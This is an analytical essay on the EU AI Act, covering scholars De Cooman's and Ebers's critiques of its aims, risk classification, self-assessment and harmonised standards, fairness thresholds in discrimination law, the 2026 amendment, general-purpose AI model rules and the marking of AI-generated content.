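In the slides, De Cooman also compares two versions of Recital 1, which states the Act's purpose. The Commission's 2021 text began with improving the internal market through uniform rules, and mentioned health, safety and fundamental rights afterwards. The 2023 text began with trustworthy, human-centric AI and a high level of protection, and put the internal market last. The 2023 text was Parliament's amendment, though De Cooman attributes it to Parliament and the Council together.

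The final Act went back to the Commission's order. Recital 1 starts with the internal market, then turns to trustworthy AI and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, although it keeps Parliament's references to democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Article 1 also puts the market first. The Act uses this order because Article 114 TFEU allows the EU to harmonise national laws to improve the internal market, but gives it no general power to protect fundamental rights.

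The order of the aims matters when they conflict. Suppose a member state wanted to ban shops from using AI to infer customers' emotions. The ban might protect privacy, but it would also stop companies from selling the same system throughout the EU. Under Recital 1, member states may not restrict AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it, so the market takes priority. For workers, however, Article 2(11) allows national laws that protect them better. Knowing only that the Act protects fundamental rights would not be enough to predict this difference.

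In his 2024 thesis, De Cooman treats this mixture as a general problem of EU internal market law. According to the abstract, EU legislators often justify a law by an implicit combination of economic, social, rights-based and risk-based reasons that are not always coherent. He concludes that the AI Act has the same defect and suggests how to make its justifications explicit and consistent. (The abstract has "more implicit" in one place, but the context requires "more explicit".) This criticism is more basic than that of fact-neutrality, because even with better evidence of how often a system causes harm, legislators would still have to decide how much harm to accept for the sake of a larger market.

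### Too much regulation or too little?

Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia, agrees with Grozdanovski and De Cooman that the evidence was thin. He extends the criticism to the negotiations, in which Parliament and the Council added banned practices and high-risk uses with little or no justification. He regards the resulting classification as a largely arbitrary political compromise.

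Ebers is more worried than De Cooman about overregulation, although he also finds gaps in the Act. He objects that Annex III can cover harmless tools, such as software that finds duplicates in a dataset, and that Article 6(3) makes providers prove that these tools are exempt. He also argues that the definition of AI is broad enough to include predictable, rule-based software, and that companies face overlapping duties under the AI Act and the laws on data protection, medical devices and machinery.

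Ebers's main objection is that the Act gives too little weight to benefits. For example, an opaque AI system may detect a disease more accurately than one doctors can interpret. EU law on medical devices allows a manufacturer to justify a risk by the benefit to patients, but Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act does. Petit and De Cooman's original model gave weight to benefits, so Ebers is close to De Cooman's earlier view on this point.

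The two scholars' concerns are compatible, because a list drawn up without good evidence can both include harmless systems and omit dangerous ones. Thin evidence cannot show which error is more common, so it does not justify making the list longer or shorter.

They differ more over fundamental rights. Ebers thinks a risk-based law is poorly suited to protecting these rights, because conduct either violates a right or does not, whereas risk is a matter of degree. This distinction is too strict, because the Charter allows proportionate limits on most rights. A court therefore often has to consider how serious an interference is before it can decide whether it violates a right.

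Ebers would fix many of the problems through guidelines, standards and changes to Annex III, and he wants the Commission to base them on evidence. The Act already requires this in some places. For example, the Commission may add an exemption to Article 6(3) only if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that the systems concerned pose no significant risk.

Some of the missing evidence should come from the monitoring and incident reports that the Act requires for high-risk systems, though for most of Annex III these will not start before December 2027. Providers of unlisted systems have no reporting duty of this kind, so the Commission will learn much more about the systems on the list than about those it may have wrongly left off.

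## 2024–2026: compliance, standards and general-purpose AI under the adopted Act

Most providers of high-risk AI systems will decide for themselves whether their systems meet the AI Act's requirements, and many will rely on technical standards to do so. De Cooman (2025) argues that this is a legitimate way to protect fundamental rights, provided that the standards leave certain decisions to others. He makes this argument in *La légitimité de la standardisation de l'équité par le Règlement (UE)*, the slides for a lecture he gave in Paris on 26 May 2025.

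### From the requirements to the CE mark

The AI Act follows the New Legislative Framework, the EU's product-safety model, in which the law sets essential requirements and standards supply the technical detail. De Cooman lists five steps for a provider:

1. Make sure that the system meets the requirements (Article 16).
2. Carry out the conformity assessment (Article 43).
3. Write the technical file and keep it (Articles 11 and 18).
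4. Issue an EU declaration of conformity (Article 47).
5. Affix the CE mark (Article 48).

In practice the technical file has to come before the assessment because the assessment relies on it. In a self-assessment under Annex VI, the company that makes the recruitment tool checks its quality management system, examines its technical file, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match the file.

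A 2008 EU decision on product rules justifies self-assessment by manufacturers on the ground that they know the design and production process best. For medicines, a public authority does the assessment before sale. De Cooman asks what makes a provider the best judge of fundamental rights. A company that makes software for ranking applicants knows how its model works, but it may know little about discrimination law or about the applicants its software rejects.

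Biometrics is the only area of Annex III in which self-assessment may not be enough. A provider of a biometric system may assess it alone only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission adopts as a fallback. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a supervisory authority, usually the data protection authority, takes the notified body's place. AI systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, go through the assessment required by the law for those products.

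### Deployers' impact assessments

The duty to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights under Article 27 is not limited to public bodies and providers of public services. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to score people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, so a private bank may need an assessment. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. (One of De Cooman's slides gives the provision as Article 28.)

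Before first using the system, the deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom this will affect and what harm they could suffer. It must also set out who will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. The deployer then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the deployer must give up the system.

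### Standards bodies as regulators

The Act requires providers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to examine their data for bias, but it gives no figures or test methods. These are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which are drafted by committees at the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. A system that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the Act, but only once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and only for the requirements that the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has requested standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

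Standards are voluntary, but a company that chooses another method must itself show that the method satisfies the law. De Cooman therefore agrees with the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius that standards bodies are the "true" regulators of AI systems. This is slightly overstated, since the legislature still decides which systems are high-risk and the Commission can refuse to publish a standard, but it is fair to say that standards bodies will tell engineers what to build.

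The EU has long regulated toys and lifts through harmonised standards. According to De Cooman, it is new to use them to protect fundamental rights, which the EU's general regulation on standardisation does not mention. The legislature foresaw some difficulty, and Article 41 of the AI Act therefore allows the Commission to adopt common specifications where standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights.

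### Are the standards legitimate?

De Cooman applies three tests from political science. *Input legitimacy* depends on whether the people affected by a rule take part in making it. EU law requires standards bodies to encourage small firms, consumer groups and trade unions to participate, but does not give these groups a vote. Small firms often lack the money to send experts to years of meetings. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) also reports unequal participation across sectors. The problem continued after the lecture. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the process more transparent.

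*Output legitimacy* depends on whether the rules work. Standards work well for making telecommunications equipment compatible. On safety, De Cooman cites the breast-implant scandal, in which a manufacturer used industrial silicone instead of the medical grade that EU law required, and a German notified body certified the implants. He says the scandal affected 40,000 women in France and 400,000 worldwide.

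The manufacturer had deceived the notified body, so the scandal is better evidence about checks on paperwork than about the quality of standards. It also suggests that an outside check may not solve the problem of self-assessment.

De Cooman then imagines a provider that certifies its own compliance with the standards but does not comply. He argues that this will be discovered only if a market surveillance authority evaluates the system, which it can do only if it has sufficient reason to think that the system presents a risk. A rejected job applicant rarely sees how a hiring tool ranked the other applicants, so the authority may never have such a reason.

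The hypothetical is realistic, but the legal claim is too strong. The EU's general market surveillance regulation, which also applies to AI systems, requires authorities to check products on an adequate scale, and they need not suspect a product before checking it. A routine check could therefore expose the false certificate if the authority has enough skilled staff. De Cooman thinks it too early to call AI standards ineffective, though he doubts they will be the best way to protect fundamental rights.

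*Throughput legitimacy* concerns the quality of the process, including whether courts can review it. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice allowed EU institutions to delegate only clearly defined executive powers that they could supervise. In a 2014 case on the EU's financial markets authority, it accepted more discretion as long as courts could review the decisions. It held in *James Elliott* (2016) that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that it can interpret them. But private bodies write the standards, so nobody can ask the Court to annul one directly. De Cooman finds control lacking both before and after a standard is adopted, which leaves the system on "shaky constitutional grounds".

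The Commission must, however, check that a standard meets its request before publishing the reference. The European Trade Union Confederation reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that the Commission would assess all the requested AI standards even before they went out for public comment. Such a check can catch a missing requirement, but it is a weaker safeguard against a badly chosen level of acceptable discrimination, because the Act gives the Commission no figure to compare that level with.

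### What a standard may decide

De Cooman's solution is to limit what standards contain. Applied to the recruitment tool, his dividing line looks like this:

| Question | May a standard answer it? |
|---|---|
| What steps should risk management include? | Yes |
| What should the technical file contain? | Yes |
| How can the company measure a gap between men's and women's results? | Yes |
| How large a gap is acceptable? | No |
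| How much accuracy may the company give up to reduce the gap? | No |

De Cooman compares AI with steel fasteners, for which a standard can specify materials that withstand temperatures above 300°C. He cites Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who consider such performance standards nearly impossible for AI because a system's behaviour depends on its data and situation. He adds that a threshold for fairness would also be a threshold for acceptable discrimination, which is a political matter. The political argument is stronger because engineers can test an AI system on a fixed dataset, but even a perfect test would not establish how much discrimination society should accept.

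The Court of Justice has not set a threshold either. *Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The Court said this gap of 8.5 percentage points did not appear large enough to suggest discrimination, but left the decision to the British courts. The House of Lords later found a similar gap considerable because it had lasted for years, but accepted the government's justification.

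De Cooman contrasts the 8.5% with a difference of 50%, which he describes as significantly high, in *Villar Láiz* (2019), a case about Spanish pensions for part-time workers. The two figures measure different things. The 50% seems to be the difference between women's 75% share of part-time workers and men's 25%, whereas the 8.5% compares how many men and women met a condition.

The same percentage-point gap can look different when expressed as a ratio. Suppose the recruitment tool shortlists 30% of men and 21.5% of women. The gap is again 8.5 points, but women succeed at only 72% of the men's rate, compared with 89% in *Seymour-Smith*. Only the recruitment tool falls below the 80% ratio that US employment law uses as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination.

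This is a problem for De Cooman's dividing line, because a standard that prescribes only the measure already influences which tools look fair. He acknowledges in his slides that choosing a definition of fairness means choosing priorities, and he would let standards offer several definitions. A provider could then pick the one that makes its tool look fairest, unless the standard required it to report results under all of them.

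### Fairness in a recital

The Act does little to define "fair". In June 2023, Parliament proposed an Article 4a that would have required everyone covered by the Act to make their best efforts to follow six general principles, including "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". The negotiators dropped the article and moved much of its wording to Recital 27. A recital helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duties. De Cooman concludes that the legislature wanted to dilute fairness. The final text omits the idea that AI's costs and benefits should be shared equally, leaves diverse design teams to voluntary codes, and mainly keeps a duty to look for discrimination caused by data.

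The loss of the principles mattered less for high-risk systems than for unlisted ones. Under Parliament's text, providers of high-risk systems would have satisfied the principles by meeting the Act's ordinary requirements, while unlisted systems would have been subject to at least a duty of best efforts.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and gave the number 4a to a different provision, which makes discrimination easier to measure. A company cannot compare results for different ethnic groups without data on ethnic origin, which EU law protects strictly. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models.

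### Who should set the threshold?

The software company still needs a figure for how large a gap is acceptable, because it cannot eliminate every gap between groups of applicants. Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk be "judged to be acceptable", but does not say who should judge. If the standards do not set that figure, the provider will. De Cooman's dividing line therefore keeps the decision away from standards bodies but leaves it to a company with a financial interest in the answer.

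Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), gives standards a larger role. He interprets the Act using a safety engineering principle that requires a company to reduce a risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. He expects standards bodies and regulators to work out acceptable levels of risk over time, and suggests that a standard might set the acceptable rate of false positives in cancer screening.

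This would give providers a usable number, but the principle suits discrimination less well than physical danger, because a company may take every affordable precaution and still have a tool that discriminates unlawfully. Teichmann allows for this by treating systematic discrimination as an unacceptable residual risk, so the law sets the limit for fundamental rights, not the cost of precautions.

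*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) also favours a test of reasonableness, but argues that such judgements need civic legitimacy. It recommends detailed guidance or involvement from regulators and meaningful input from the people affected.

The Commission is probably best placed to set thresholds for particular uses, which it could do through common specifications. Representatives of the member states vote on these, and the EU courts can review them. A threshold should only trigger further scrutiny, as the American 80% rule does. A gap above the threshold would oblige the provider to justify its tool, but a gap below it would not prove the tool fair. This would give companies a figure to work with and avoid De Cooman's main worry, an official finding that a system is "fair enough".

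### Late standards and the cost of waiting

Most of the standards do not exist yet. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that AI is hard to standardise because its behaviour is partly random and depends on data. According to ETUC, the Commission largely blamed a shortage of technical experts.

The first harmonised standard under the Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced its publication in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026. The standard deals with how a company organises its work, which is the kind of standard De Cooman accepts. The real test of his dividing line will be the standards on risk management and bias, which are not yet available. Until they are, providers of biometric systems cannot rely on them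 to choose self-assessment.

The delay is one of the reasons for the 2026 amendment, which postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. According to its second recital, late standards and late national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Interviews reported in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) support this explanation. The researchers held 15 interviews with companies and civil society organisations in September and October 2025, followed by a workshop. Companies generally supported the risk-based approach but struggled to classify their systems, pay for the documentation and work out who was responsible for what. Small firms bore a disproportionate burden. Some of the interview material concerned "calculated non-compliance", which makes De Cooman's dishonest provider more plausible.

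Fifteen interviews can show what kinds of problems exist, but not how common they are. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, so the companies were partly describing costs they expected. The German AI Association, an industry group, supported the study, and Kilian holds posts there and at an AI-testing company. However, the civil society groups also asked for timely guidance and standards, while warning against weakening rights.

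The amendment addresses some of the companies' complaints. The Commission may now limit duties under the AI Act where product law already gives equivalent protection. The European Parliament and Council also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that a feature meant only for convenience or better performance does not make a system high-risk. De Cooman does not appear to have published a comment on the amendment.

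### General-purpose AI models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Since August 2025, providers have had to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act treats the most capable models as carrying "systemic risk", and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must also evaluate and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models against attacks. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

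These rules fit awkwardly with classification by use, because the same model can rank job applicants and filter spam. *Conformity Assessment for High Risk AI system providers* (2026), from the Cypriot standards body CYS, compares the duties for high-risk systems with those for models and shows no equivalent for models of the duties on human oversight, logging and quality management. In *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence* (2024), Martin Ebers considers the category of general-purpose AI inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach. But the category has a practical reason, because if the recruitment company builds its tool on someone else's language model, only the model's provider knows how it was trained, and the company needs some of that information to meet its own duties.

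The ULiège list of De Cooman's work includes no publication that takes a position on the rules for general-purpose AI models. In his slides for an earlier lecture, *The Standardization of Artificial Intelligence* (De Cooman, 2024), he quotes Article 40, which extends the presumption of conformity to these models, but does not discuss what that means for them.

### Marking AI-generated content

De Cooman has written about generative AI mainly in connection with art. Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate images, text, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way. In his slides for a Dublin lecture, *In praise of authentication*, De Cooman (2025) treats this requirement as a rule of origin, like the customs rules that determine which country a product comes from.

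His argument starts from a buyer who cannot tell good products from poor ones. If a good one is worth 20, a poor one is worth 10 and both are equally likely, the buyer will offer 15. Sellers of good products then lose money and may leave the market. De Cooman fears that the same could happen to human artists if buyers value AI art less but cannot recognise it. He cites weaker auction results, doubts about copyright and an experiment that found a bias against AI art, but accepts that the difference in value still needs empirical proof.

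In customs law, a product made in several countries originates in the one where it last underwent a substantial transformation. De Cooman would similarly call a work human-made only if the human contribution was substantial compared with the machine's. In an earlier blog post, *The Economic Consequences of Generative AI on the Art Market*, De Cooman rejected a simple split between human and machine, since some AI-assisted works owe more to their human users than others do.

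Article 50(2) applies a different test, based on the machine's contribution rather than the artist's. It exempts AI that assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input. A picture that an artist refined through hundreds of prompts would therefore normally still need a mark.

The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to practice*. The limits of the exemptions are so unclear that some advisers recommend marking all output, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Can copyright law benefit from the marking requirement of the AI Act?* An art buyer with the right software could then find out that an artist had used AI, but not how much of the work was the artist's own.
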